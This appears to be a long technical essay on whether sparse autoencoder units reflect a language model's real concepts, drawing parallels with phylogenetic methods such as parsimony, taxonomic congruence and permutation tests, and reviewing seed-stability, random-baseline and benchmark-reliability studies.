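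At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by tricks that were not in the training data. A linear classifier on the raw activations was almost perfect. A classifier that used one SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 units could, but it did clearly worse than the linear classifier on the new tricks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team lowered the priority of SAE research in 2025, but it kept SAEs as a tool for finding problems in datasets.

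Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the steering result. They matched units to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum and tuned each unit's strength separately. On several forums, steering with these units scored about as high as LoRA did in *AxBench*, though still worse than prompting. But Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the whole list of labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts that had a well-matched unit in the dictionary. Their result therefore shows that some units steer well, even if the average unit steers poorly.

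### When usefulness is evidence of reality

Kantamneni and colleagues tested dictionaries on practical tasks because nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with a dictionary. They reasoned that a dictionary that improved understanding should also help with a task on which success is hard to fake. Such a success would support the dictionary's units only to the extent that a dictionary with the wrong units would have failed.

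The headline study aimed to learn about readers, so a unit that captured a regularity in the text might well have been useful even if no later layer used it. Similarly, "fish" is a useful category for a fisheries manager, although cladists reject it. Peng and colleagues point out that once researchers have a hypothesis, they can test it by labeling the headlines directly, without the activations. This makes the method safer to use, but it also means that a confirmed hypothesis reveals little about the network.

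Detection is weak evidence too. The word-count method scored 0.914 without using the Gemma models' activations, so a high score can't show that a unit is one of the model's variables.

Failure at detection is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear classifier could have combined many concepts while the SAE worked as intended. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE missed it. They found that a linear classifier trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some relevant information. But information that helps a classifier is not necessarily a variable the network uses.

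Steering is more informative because it changes the activation, and the result depends on what later layers do with it. Prompting works better, but this has little bearing on whether the units are real, since these models were trained to follow instructions. More importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen's units usually produced the topic their tags predicted, even when the researchers skipped a step that selected units by their effect on the output. This suggests that the match between unit and topic was not just a pattern in the Stack Exchange posts. But steering with a "red square" unit would make a model write about red squares even if later layers read color and shape separately, so steering can succeed when the division into units is wrong.

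## What agreement between dictionaries shows

If a network has units of its own, two dictionaries trained separately on its activations should find many of the same ones. A realist can therefore treat repeated discovery as evidence that a unit is real. Pheneticists similarly expected different sets of characters, such as the legs and the wings of the same insects, to lead to much the same classification of organisms. Biologists call this agreement taxonomic congruence.

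By about 1980, cladists and pheneticists were competing over whose classifications were more congruent, meaning that they changed less from one set of characters to another. Mickevich, Schuh and other cladists reported that theirs were. Sokal, Rohlf and Colless re-examined the comparisons and could not confirm this. Comparing the methods this way made sense only if a method that gives more consistent classifications is also more likely to give correct ones.

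### Trees from five proteins

Penny, Foulds and Hendy (1982) used congruence to test evolution after the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that Darwinism was not a testable theory. They used parsimony to build separate trees of 11 mammals from the sequences of five proteins. If the animals share one history, each protein should carry a record of it, and the trees should look alike.

Eleven species can be arranged in 34,459,425 different unrooted trees, so two trees rarely match closely by chance. Penny and colleagues compared pairs of trees using the Robinson–Foulds distance. Each internal branch of a tree divides the species into two sets, and the distance is the number of divisions found in only one of the two trees. A fully branched tree of 11 species has eight internal branches, so the largest possible distance is 16. Hendy, Steel and colleagues (1988) give the odds for random pairs of trees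 in *Families of Trees and Consensus*. For example, a distance of exactly 6 occurs about once in 25,000 pairs.

The trees from the five proteins were far more alike than random trees would be. Rodrigo (2009) credits the study with turning a comparison by eye into a statistical test, but doubts that it tested evolution. If the trees had disagreed, biologists would have looked for an evolutionary explanation, such as genes moving between species, rather than give up the theory.

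Sober and Steel (2002), in *Testing the Hypothesis of Common Ancestry*, argue that agreement is a weak test too. Four lineages with no common ancestor can still produce it. If almost every character evolves from state 0 to state 1 in two of them and stays at 0 in the other two, any set of characters will show the same pattern, and parsimony will group unrelated lineages. Conversely, two proteins that evolve by different rules can give different trees even though the species have a single history.

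The proteins did disagree in places. Hendy and colleagues later clustered 31 of the shortest trees from six proteins, taken separately and combined, and found that trees from the same protein mostly grouped together. They concluded that each protein departs from the true tree in its own way. For example, one might separate the rabbit from the rodents while the others keep them together. If so, a grouping supported by several proteins is more trustworthy than one supported by many characters from a single protein.

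### How more data can confirm the wrong tree

*Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading* (Felsenstein, 1978) works out when parsimony favors the wrong tree however much data is used. Its example has four species, with A and B on one side of a central branch and C and D on the other. Each character is in state 0 or 1 and can change in either direction. The probability of a change is p on the long branches to A and C, and q on the short branches to B and D and on the central branch, with q less than one half.

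Parsimony selects the tree that needs the fewest changes, so only characters that divide the species into two pairs affect the result. If A and B have one state and C and D have the other, the true tree needs one change and any other tree needs two. Parsimony therefore selects the pairing that the most characters support.

To find the share of characters that support each pairing, start where the branches to A and B meet and call the state there 0. The share that supports the true pairing, AB against CD, is

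T = (1 − q)·2pq(1 − p)(1 − q) + q·[(1 − p)²(1 − q)² + p²q²]

The first term covers characters that did not change on the central branch but changed in both A and B, or in both C and D. The second covers characters that changed on the central branch and on either none or all four of the outer branches.

The share that supports the false pairing, AC against BD, is

F = (1 − q)·[p²(1 − q)² + (1 − p)²q²] + q·2pq(1 − p)(1 − q)

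Most of this comes from p², the chance that A and C both changed independently. Subtracting and simplifying gives

T − F = (1 − 2q)·[q(1 − q) − p²]

Because q is less than one half, the sign depends only on the second bracket. When p² is greater than q(1 − q), more characters support the false pairing than the true one.

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, p² is 0.09 and q(1 − q) is 0.0475. About 4.1% of characters then support the true pairing, 7.9% support AC against BD, and 2.3% support AD against BC. The rest don't distinguish the trees. With 100 characters, the true tree could have the most support by chance, but with 10,000, about 411 would support it and 793 would support the false pairing of AC against BD. Collecting more data therefore makes choosing the false tree more likely.

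It also makes the mistake look well supported. If a biologist divided the 10,000 characters at random into ten sets and built a tree from each, all ten trees would almost certainly show the same wrong pairing, and a test of congruence would give a perfect result.

A cladist can reply that all this depends on an assumed model. We can say that parsimony converges on the wrong tree only after specifying how characters change, and Felsenstein's model assumes that every character changes independently with the same probabilities. Felsenstein conceded that real characters hardly ever behave like this. He preferred maximum likelihood, which picks the tree that would make the observed data most probable, but he conceded that it requires a model biologists can believe and that they will hardly ever have one. Parsimony also works well in his model when parallel changes are rare. If q is 0.05, it converges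 on the true tree as long as p is below about 0.22.

But an unrealistic model doesn't show that parsimony works on real organisms, and Felsenstein thought systematists should treat their methods as "guilty until proven innocent". He is clearly right on the narrower question of what agreement proves. A single possible case in which every sample of characters leads to the same wrong tree shows that agreement between samples can't establish a tree by itself.

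Sparse dictionaries can go wrong in the same way. In the color-and-shape example, every well-trained run would find units such as "red square", even if the network reads color and shape separately. A critic would therefore predict perfect agreement between runs in this case.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

In practice, separate training runs are far from perfect agreement. Early reports were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, described its runs as robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) later compared dictionaries unit by unit in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

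Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 units each on one layer of Pythia-160m. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. The units come out in an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each unit in one dictionary with a unit in the other and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A unit counted as shared if both pairings matched it with the same unit, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

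Only 42% of the units were shared, and only 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 units trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Two random directions in a space with several hundred dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity close to zero, so chance would produce far fewer matches at 0.7. Like the protein trees, the dictionaries agree more than chance can explain, but not enough for anyone to treat one of them as the answer.

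Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of the units in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every unit had the same 42% chance of turning up in each new run, only about 1% would have had no match. So some units must turn up often and others almost never.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this split with 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. For each unit in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. They called a unit stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The encoder made a large difference:

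| Encoder | Active units | Explained variance | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The encoder that learns the most consistent features across training runs also has the least accurate reconstruction. Its stability may come partly from its L1 penalty, which can favor a single decomposition where a limit on the number of active units would allow several. A rule that excludes more of the possible decompositions will produce more agreement between dictionaries, whether or not it selects the one the network uses.

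The overlap percentages also make the disagreement look more important than it is, because they count every unit equally. In the main GPT-2 test, the unstable units were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and the stable ones on 0.44%. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this difference by removing four unstable units for every stable one, but removing the stable units still damaged the reconstruction much more.

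### How much of the disagreement is unfinished training?

Some of the units might have matched with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter threshold of 0.9 and tracks the overlap during training. For SAEs with 16,384 units, the overlap rose to about 20% after 200 million activations. For SAEs with 2,048 units, it reached 31% after 100 million. Training repeatedly on the same 12,288 activations instead produced almost no matches. The match rate therefore depends partly on how much data the SAEs were trained on.

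More training does not seem to remove the problem, though. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share leveled off at about 8%.

Dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same weights. Balagansky and colleagues matched units between neighboring layers of Gemma 2, using Google DeepMind's public dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that all of those dictionaries had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the good matches depend on this. Agreement that comes from a shared seed gives no reason to believe the results.

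### When the region repeats but the units don't

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable units of one dictionary, taken together, lie mostly in a limited part of activation space, and that the unstable units of other dictionaries lie in nearly the same part. Each run divides this region differently, but the overlap suggests that unstable units are not just noise.

An artificial case shows how SAEs trained with different seeds could learn different directions. Each activation was the sum of eight directions chosen from a list of 100, in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were spread throughout the space, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. The directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because two directions are enough to reach any point in a plane and there are many ways to choose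 them.

In this case, there was a correct list, and the SAEs still disagreed about part of it. Disagreement therefore shows that the data and the training rule weren't enough to determine one set of directions, not that the network has no units of its own. A reader of a single dictionary has no grounds for treating an unstable unit as *the* way the network divides that region. Gerasimov and colleagues add that other unstable units may have other causes.

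A pluralist could also accept this result. Bushnaq's example of a thousand animals represented in fifty dimensions is a milder version of the 20 directions in a plane, and the same region can be divided by animal or by attribute. Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds isn't enough to tell whether a region has one correct division that the SAE can't find or several correct divisions.

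### Making dictionaries agree

Several groups have tried to make SAEs more repeatable. In 2025, Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs, which tie each direction to typical points from the data. This limits how much the starting weights can affect it. Marks and colleagues trained two SAEs together and encouraged them to become similar.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the units from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the units that had reappeared most often to initialize a new dictionary. After a little more training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. The extra training moved some units toward less stable directions, which suggests that a few of those directions are useful for reconstruction.

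These methods solve a practical problem, since two research groups can't discuss a unit that exists in only one of their dictionaries. They add less to the case for realism. Principal component analysis gives the same components each time it is run on the same data, and UPGMA gives the same tree, but this repeatability doesn't prove that either result is true. When a constraint produces the agreement, the agreement is mostly evidence about the constraint. The pooled dictionary is somewhat better evidence because its units first had to appear in runs that didn't influence one another, although all of those runs used the same encoder and sparsity rule.

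### Do units survive in larger dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues' atomic theory predicts that the common units in smaller dictionaries will also appear in larger ones. To test this, they trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 units, and k rose with size from 32 to 128.

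A unit counted as persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-unit dictionaries, 72.6% of units were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for Nemotron. More common units were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Clusters from k-means, a standard clustering method, got smaller as their number grew, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad units as smaller ones and added narrow ones.

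This is compatible with the seed results, because persistent units from the smaller dictionary would make up only about 2% of the largest one. The common units can be very stable while many of the rare ones change from run to run.

The match threshold of 0.7 is more lenient than it sounds, however. Suppose that red, blue, square and circle have directions at right angles and that "red square" is an equal mixture of red and square. Its cosine similarity with "red" is then 1/√2, or about 0.71, which counts as a match. In fact, all four combinations can find a partner:

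- "red square" with "red"
- "red circle" with "circle"
- "blue square" with "square"
- "blue circle" with "blue"

A test at 0.7 would therefore show complete agreement between two dictionaries that divide the activations differently, so it would not detect the difference that realists and critics are arguing about.

Peng and colleagues partly address this by also comparing *when* units are active, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7. If the four kinds of object are equally common, the activities of "red square" and "red" correlate at only about 0.58, so this test would separate them. Under this test, 59.7% of the Gemini units and 66.4% of the Nemotron units were persistent. The lenient threshold therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result, although a "red square" unit that appeared at every size would still pass both tests.

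### A parent feature that comes back

Peng and colleagues predicted that lost parent features return in still larger dictionaries. They tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: places, biological species and the first letters of words. On average, the SAEs recovered every level of these hierarchies best at one of the two largest sizes.

The clearest case of a lost parent is the Gemini unit for text that starts with "a". The table gives the share of texts with each two-letter beginning on which that unit was active:

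| Units in dictionary | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of units the SAE has available for a family. For example, the family might be pets, with dogs and cats as the children. With one unit, the SAE represents the family by a direction that is mostly "pet", and the unit is active for both animals. With two, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no unit is active for all pets. With three, it can have separate units for pet, dog and cat. In the dictionary of 2,048 units, the unit for "ab" was indeed a mixture, with a substantial part along the "a" direction.

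To describe such mixtures, they treated the units of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms. This makes the explanation easy to follow but can't show that those units are basic, since an even larger dictionary might divide them again. Better evidence is that the directions for different two-letter beginnings became less alike. Their median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 units to 0.008 with 131,072, as expected if each direction no longer included part of their common parent.

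But the largest dictionaries also had a higher k, and when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones the same k, the "a" unit never went missing. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active units. This fits the three-unit case, because a text about a dog needs two active units once "pet" and "dog" are separate. It also agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that setting L0 too low mixes features together.

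The result partly supports the realist, because the parent feature could be found at every dictionary size and its disappearance was therefore not evidence against it. It also gives the critic some support, since whether a reader saw the feature depended on a number the analyst had chosen. If k caused the "a" unit to return, its return gives little support to the more surprising prediction that lost parents come back because dictionaries get bigger.

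### Different texts and different networks

Changing the training data is a harder test than changing the seed, because a unit that depends on the quirks of one collection of text should disappear. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 units on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia data and another that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on which two dictionaries were compared. For principal components, the match rate was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

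The comparison shows that similar data don't make every method give similar directions. It isn't a very demanding test, though, because principal components must all be at right angles, and when two of them explain nearly the same amount of variance, a small change in the data can rotate both. An SAE could give more consistent directions than PCA and still be finding regularities that belong to the text. Wikipedia and other websites both discuss food, so a food unit could appear in both dictionaries even if it reflected only the way people write about restaurants.

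Agreement between networks has the same weakness. The Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries had 131,072 units each, and about 11,000 pairs of units, one from each dictionary, had activity that correlated at 0.7 or higher. The matches included units for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. These matches are good evidence that the units aren't accidents of one network or one seed. But both networks learned from human writing, and the dictionaries were applied to the same texts, so the units may match because of the texts.

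All of these tests also used embedding models, so they can't show whether later layers use the units that persist. Peng and colleagues call the residual streams of language models an obvious next place to look.

### Agreement between methods that could fail differently

A match between dictionaries counts for more if it would have been unlikely had the unit been wrong. Training with another seed tests whether a unit depended on the starting weights, and training on another collection of text tests whether it depended on the data. Neither tests whether it depended on the preference for few active units, because every run shares that preference. Using a hundred seeds instead of two doesn't help with this, just as using 10,000 characters instead of 100 didn't help correct parsimony.

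The obvious remedy is to compare different methods, but this helps only if they don't make the same mistake. In Felsenstein's four-species example, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, B and D differ on about 14% of characters, A and C on about 43%, and every other pair on 32% to 34%. UPGMA would therefore join B with D first and add A and C afterwards. Without its root, that tree pairs A with C and B with D, the same wrong pairing that parsimony produces.

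So a pheneticist and a cladist would agree and both be wrong, even though their methods come from rival schools. Unequal rates of change cause both errors. UPGMA pairs B and D because they have hardly changed, and parsimony pairs A and C because they happen to have changed in the same way. Maximum likelihood with the correct model would find the true tree given enough data, so its disagreement with the other two would be the useful clue to their error.

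If a ReLU dictionary and a TopK dictionary contain the same unit, it is less likely to result from the shape of one encoder's regions. But both encoders favor sparse codes, so both could merge "red" and "square" into "red square" or leave the same exceptions in a general unit. A match with a method that doesn't favor sparse codes, such as one that starts from the network's weights, would be much stronger evidence. If that method also found "red square", the critic could no longer attribute the unit to sparsity. If it found "red" and "square" separately, agreement among any number of SAEs would not outweigh that result.

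## Whether random networks and random dictionaries pass the same tests

UPGMA returns a tree for any table of characters, even one filled in by coin flips, because some pair of organisms always has the smallest distance. An SAE likewise returns a dictionary for any set of activations. A good score for a tree or dictionary is therefore evidence of real structure only if the score would have been lower without that structure. Researchers test this with a null model, a comparison case from which they have removed the structure they are looking for.

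### Trees from shuffled characters

Parsimony also finds trees in random data. Hillis and Huelsenbeck (1992), in *Signal, Noise, and Reliability in Molecular Phylogenetic Analyses*, made 8,000 tables of random characters for between 5 and 25 species. Biologists often took it as a good sign when one tree needed fewer changes than every other tree, but random data frequently passed this test. With nine species, which have 135,135 possible unrooted trees, 500 random two-state characters produced a single best tree more than 70% of the time. For tables of this size, even a margin of six changes over the second-best tree couldn't rule out random data at the usual 5% level.

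Archie proposed a stricter comparison in 1989. Faith and Cranston (1991), in *Could a Cladogram This Short Have Arisen by Chance Alone?*, proposed a similar one, partly because they thought cladistic algorithms impose structure. Their permutation test works like this:

1. Find the tree that needs the fewest changes for the real data. Its length is the number of changes.
2. Shuffle the states of each character among the species, separately for each character.
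3. Find the shortest tree for the shuffled table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a shuffled table gives a tree at least as short as the real one.

Shuffling keeps the number of species with each state but removes any tendency for different characters to support the same groups. If none of 99 shuffled tables gives a tree as short as the real table's, the real tree is the shortest of 100, and the test's p-value is 0.01.

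Hillis and Huelsenbeck preferred a quicker test based on skewness. They took the lengths of all possible trees, or of 10,000 random ones, and calculated

g₁ = (average of (T − T̄)³) / s³

where T is a tree's length, T̄ is the average length and s is the standard deviation. When characters agree, few trees are nearly as short as the best one, so the distribution has a long tail on the short side and g₁ is negative. With random characters, the distribution is closer to symmetrical. For ten species and 100 two-state characters, g₁ fell below −0.26 in only 5% of random tables.

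One of their examples used the cytochrome b gene from ten vertebrates. Its g₁ was −0.374, which easily passed the test. But when they considered only trees that kept the rat, mouse and cow together, g₁ rose to 0.118, no better than random. That one group accounted for nearly all of the structure, so the good score for the whole tree was not evidence for its other branches.

### How a wrong tree can pass

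The permutation test also fails on Felsenstein's four-species example, in which parsimony converges on the wrong tree. Of the example's 10,000 characters, about 1,435 distinguish the trees, and 793 of those support the wrong one. After shuffling, each of the three possible trees would have the support of about 478, give or take a few dozen. The wrong tree is therefore far shorter than chance would produce, so it passes the test.

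Grant and Kluge argue in *Data exploration in phylogenetic inference* (2003) that the permutation test detects only a departure from randomness. Any dependence between characters can cause one, such as when two measurements reflect the same underlying change. They add that a version of the test for single groups can give significant support to two groups that contradict each other. In 1992, Bult, Källersjö and colleagues criticized the skewness test for depending too much on how common each state was. They preferred permutation tests, but warned that a test based on the length of the shortest tree can imply strong structure in ambiguous data.

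In *Probabilism and Phylogenetic Inference*, Siddall and Kluge (1997) objected to the whole approach. They argued that evolution happened once, so there is no population of histories to which such probabilities could apply. This is a reasonable objection to calling a tree 99% likely, but a permutation test can be read as measuring only how often a program finds such a short tree in data without any history. The objection is weaker still for neural networks, which researchers can retrain as often as they like.

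Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. If shuffled data give trees as short as the one built from the real data, a biologist has little reason to believe that tree.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same reasoning to SAEs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has learned nothing if its weights are random. If its dictionary scores as well as a trained network's, the score can't be evidence of learned categories. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

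- the trained network
- the network as it was before training
- a network with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix
- the same random network, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network
- a control with trained weights, in which every token gets a new random vector each time it occurs

Most of the dictionaries were TopK SAEs with 32 active units per token. The researchers sampled 100 units from each and had a Llama model describe them. The model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the unit.

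For the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random networks' reconstruction scores were also much closer to the trained network's than to the control's. In the smallest models, the random networks had lower interpretability scores than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

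One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each unit, Heap and colleagues added up its activity on each distinct token and calculated the entropy of the result, which is higher when the activity is more spread out. A unit active only on "menu" has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained network but tended to stay low in the random networks, because most of their units responded to one or a few tokens.

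The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't distinguish a trained network from the control. In the later layers of the large model, only the trained network had both high entropy and descriptions that predicted its units' activity.

Some earlier comparisons had different results. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered considerably more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is unusual because its meaningful concepts tend to be rare, so a method that looks for rare things finds meaningful ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

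### Why random weights can give readable units

A random network still receives real text. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of a few feature directions, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W:

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + … + aₘ(Wfₘ)

Multiplying the input by a matrix changes the directions that make it up but not the amount of each. A sparse description of the input therefore also gives a sparse description of the output, with units active on the same tokens. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in a small simulation the pattern also held after a layer with ReLUs.

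Heap and colleagues also found signs of a second cause. Random layers made their inputs easier to describe sparsely, even when the inputs were noise. They leave open which cause matters more in random transformers. But the noise control shows that sparsity alone doesn't make units readable. Although the control's network is fully trained, it receives a different input each time "restaurant" appears, so no unit can respond to the word reliably.

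A unit for the word "restaurant" is thus weak evidence that a network has learned anything. A unit that is active on "restaurant", "menu" and "kitchen" is better evidence, because fully random embeddings give the three words unrelated vectors. If the embeddings are trained, those vectors may already be similar before the first layer.

A random network passes token identities along, so an SAE that finds units for single tokens may be describing it correctly. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs fail on either random or trained networks.

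### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed that good reconstruction can hide wrong directions, also tested real language models. They kept the trained network and made part of the dictionary random:

- **Frozen decoder:** The directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder's weights stay random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
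- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The encoder learns normally, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse probing here tests whether a single unit can predict a label, such as a person's profession. In causal editing, researchers replace some unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as its language. The score averages success at changing one fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

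The three baseline figures don't come from the same kind of dictionary. The soft-frozen decoder supplied those for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder supplied the one for probing. These are the averages over three seeds for a BatchTopK SAE with 160 active units, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
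| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, fitted to the data's spread | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, uniformly random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Of the baselines Korznikov and colleagues tested, the one that scored best on probing used directions drawn at random but with the covariance of real activations. These directions tend to point where the activations vary most, so they contain some information from the data.

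### How much of the soft-frozen dictionary is random?

The soft-frozen dictionary is much less random than its name suggests. At the limit, each of its directions has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any direction of length one at right angles to it. The squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so 36% of it is free to learn.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any unit can match a given feature to within 0.8 is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But partial alignment is easy. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with a given feature, while a soft-frozen direction can reach 0.6 even if it starts at a right angle to the feature. That is not far below the similarity of 0.71 between "red square" and "red".

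They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves about 10% of the squared length free. The editing score fell only to 0.681, compared with 0.562 when uniformly random directions couldn't move at all. A small learned part therefore seems to account for much of the editing performance. This supports their warning that a good editing score doesn't show that a unit points the right way, but it also means the soft-frozen result can't show that random directions are good enough.

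Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also learn mainly by small adjustments. After 5% of one training run, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions were still close to their starts. Comparisons between seeds suggest that this does not describe finished dictionaries. If two units with unrelated starts learned the same u within the 0.8 limit, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.36. But in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries, 42% of units matched at 0.7 or more, so many units must have moved further from their starts.

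### How the strictly random parts did

Freezing part of a dictionary tests a score only if the score depends on that part. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a unit is active, which the encoder determines. The encoder could learn freely in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen dictionaries, so their good results on these two scores don't show that random activity patterns are readable.

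The frozen encoder, which is the relevant comparison, did clearly worse than the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its units had an interpretability score above 0.7, whereas the trained units averaged 0.90. In probing, its advantage over chance (0.5) was about 60% of the trained SAE's. That is still a lot for random patterns, and Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 units will correlate with almost any concept. Someone who searches a whole dictionary for the best "profession" unit should expect to find a fairly good one even if the network has no such category.

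The frozen decoder's random directions matter for editing. An edit with no effect scores 0.5, because it completely fails to change the target fact but leaves all the others alone. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, and the frozen decoders scored about 0.06 above it. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and every frozen version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. We can learn little from these near-ties, because no dictionary there did much better than an edit with no effect.

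Across the models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is also weak evidence that two methods are equal, so it is too strong to say that the strictly random baselines "match" trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves. The results support that criticism, because a probing score of 0.72 is much less impressive when a random encoder scores 0.64.

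### Filtering out chance correlations

Testing many units at once can also produce false positives. If 512 units have nothing to do with sentiment, about 26 of them will still pass a test at the 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the units. The copies correlate with one another as the originals do, but carry no extra information about the label.

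Enkhbayar took the 512 most active units of a Pythia-70M dictionary, made a knockoff of each, and used all 1,024 variables to predict whether sentences from movie reviews were positive. Each unit's score W is the size of its weight in the prediction minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For a unit with no real connection to sentiment, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of very negative scores therefore estimates how many of the very positive ones are false. The method selects units with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

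(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries to 10% or less. It selected 129 units, so at most 11 others had equally large negative scores.

The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs imitate the units well. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly describes units that are often exactly zero. The conclusion that the other 75% of units are noise or spurious correlations is also mistaken. A unit for French cooking need not predict sentiment, so its rejection here doesn't show that it is noise.

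Knockoffs guard well against chance correlations with a label but, like other detection tests, they can't show that the network uses a unit. A random transformer could have a unit that responds to the word "terrible", which would predict bad reviews and could pass the knockoff test.

### Can the benchmarks detect a difference?

A trained dictionary and a random one can also get similar scores because the test is too noisy to separate them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests and the source of several of Korznikov and colleagues' measures. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma dictionary, changing only the test's random seed, and worked out how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

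| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one unit, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing with one unit, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 units removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

By this standard, one run of the five-dataset probing test couldn't reliably distinguish 0.69 from 0.72, though averaging over seeds helps. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen encoder is large enough to detect. The 113-dataset version, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, was the most reliable test overall.

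Targeted probe perturbation removes the units most important for recognizing one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this spares the other categories. Spurious correlation removal deletes units linked to a misleading cue, such as gender, and measures how much less a classifier relies on it. Besides noise, another problem is that when these tests removed 500 units, their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made the dictionaries worse.

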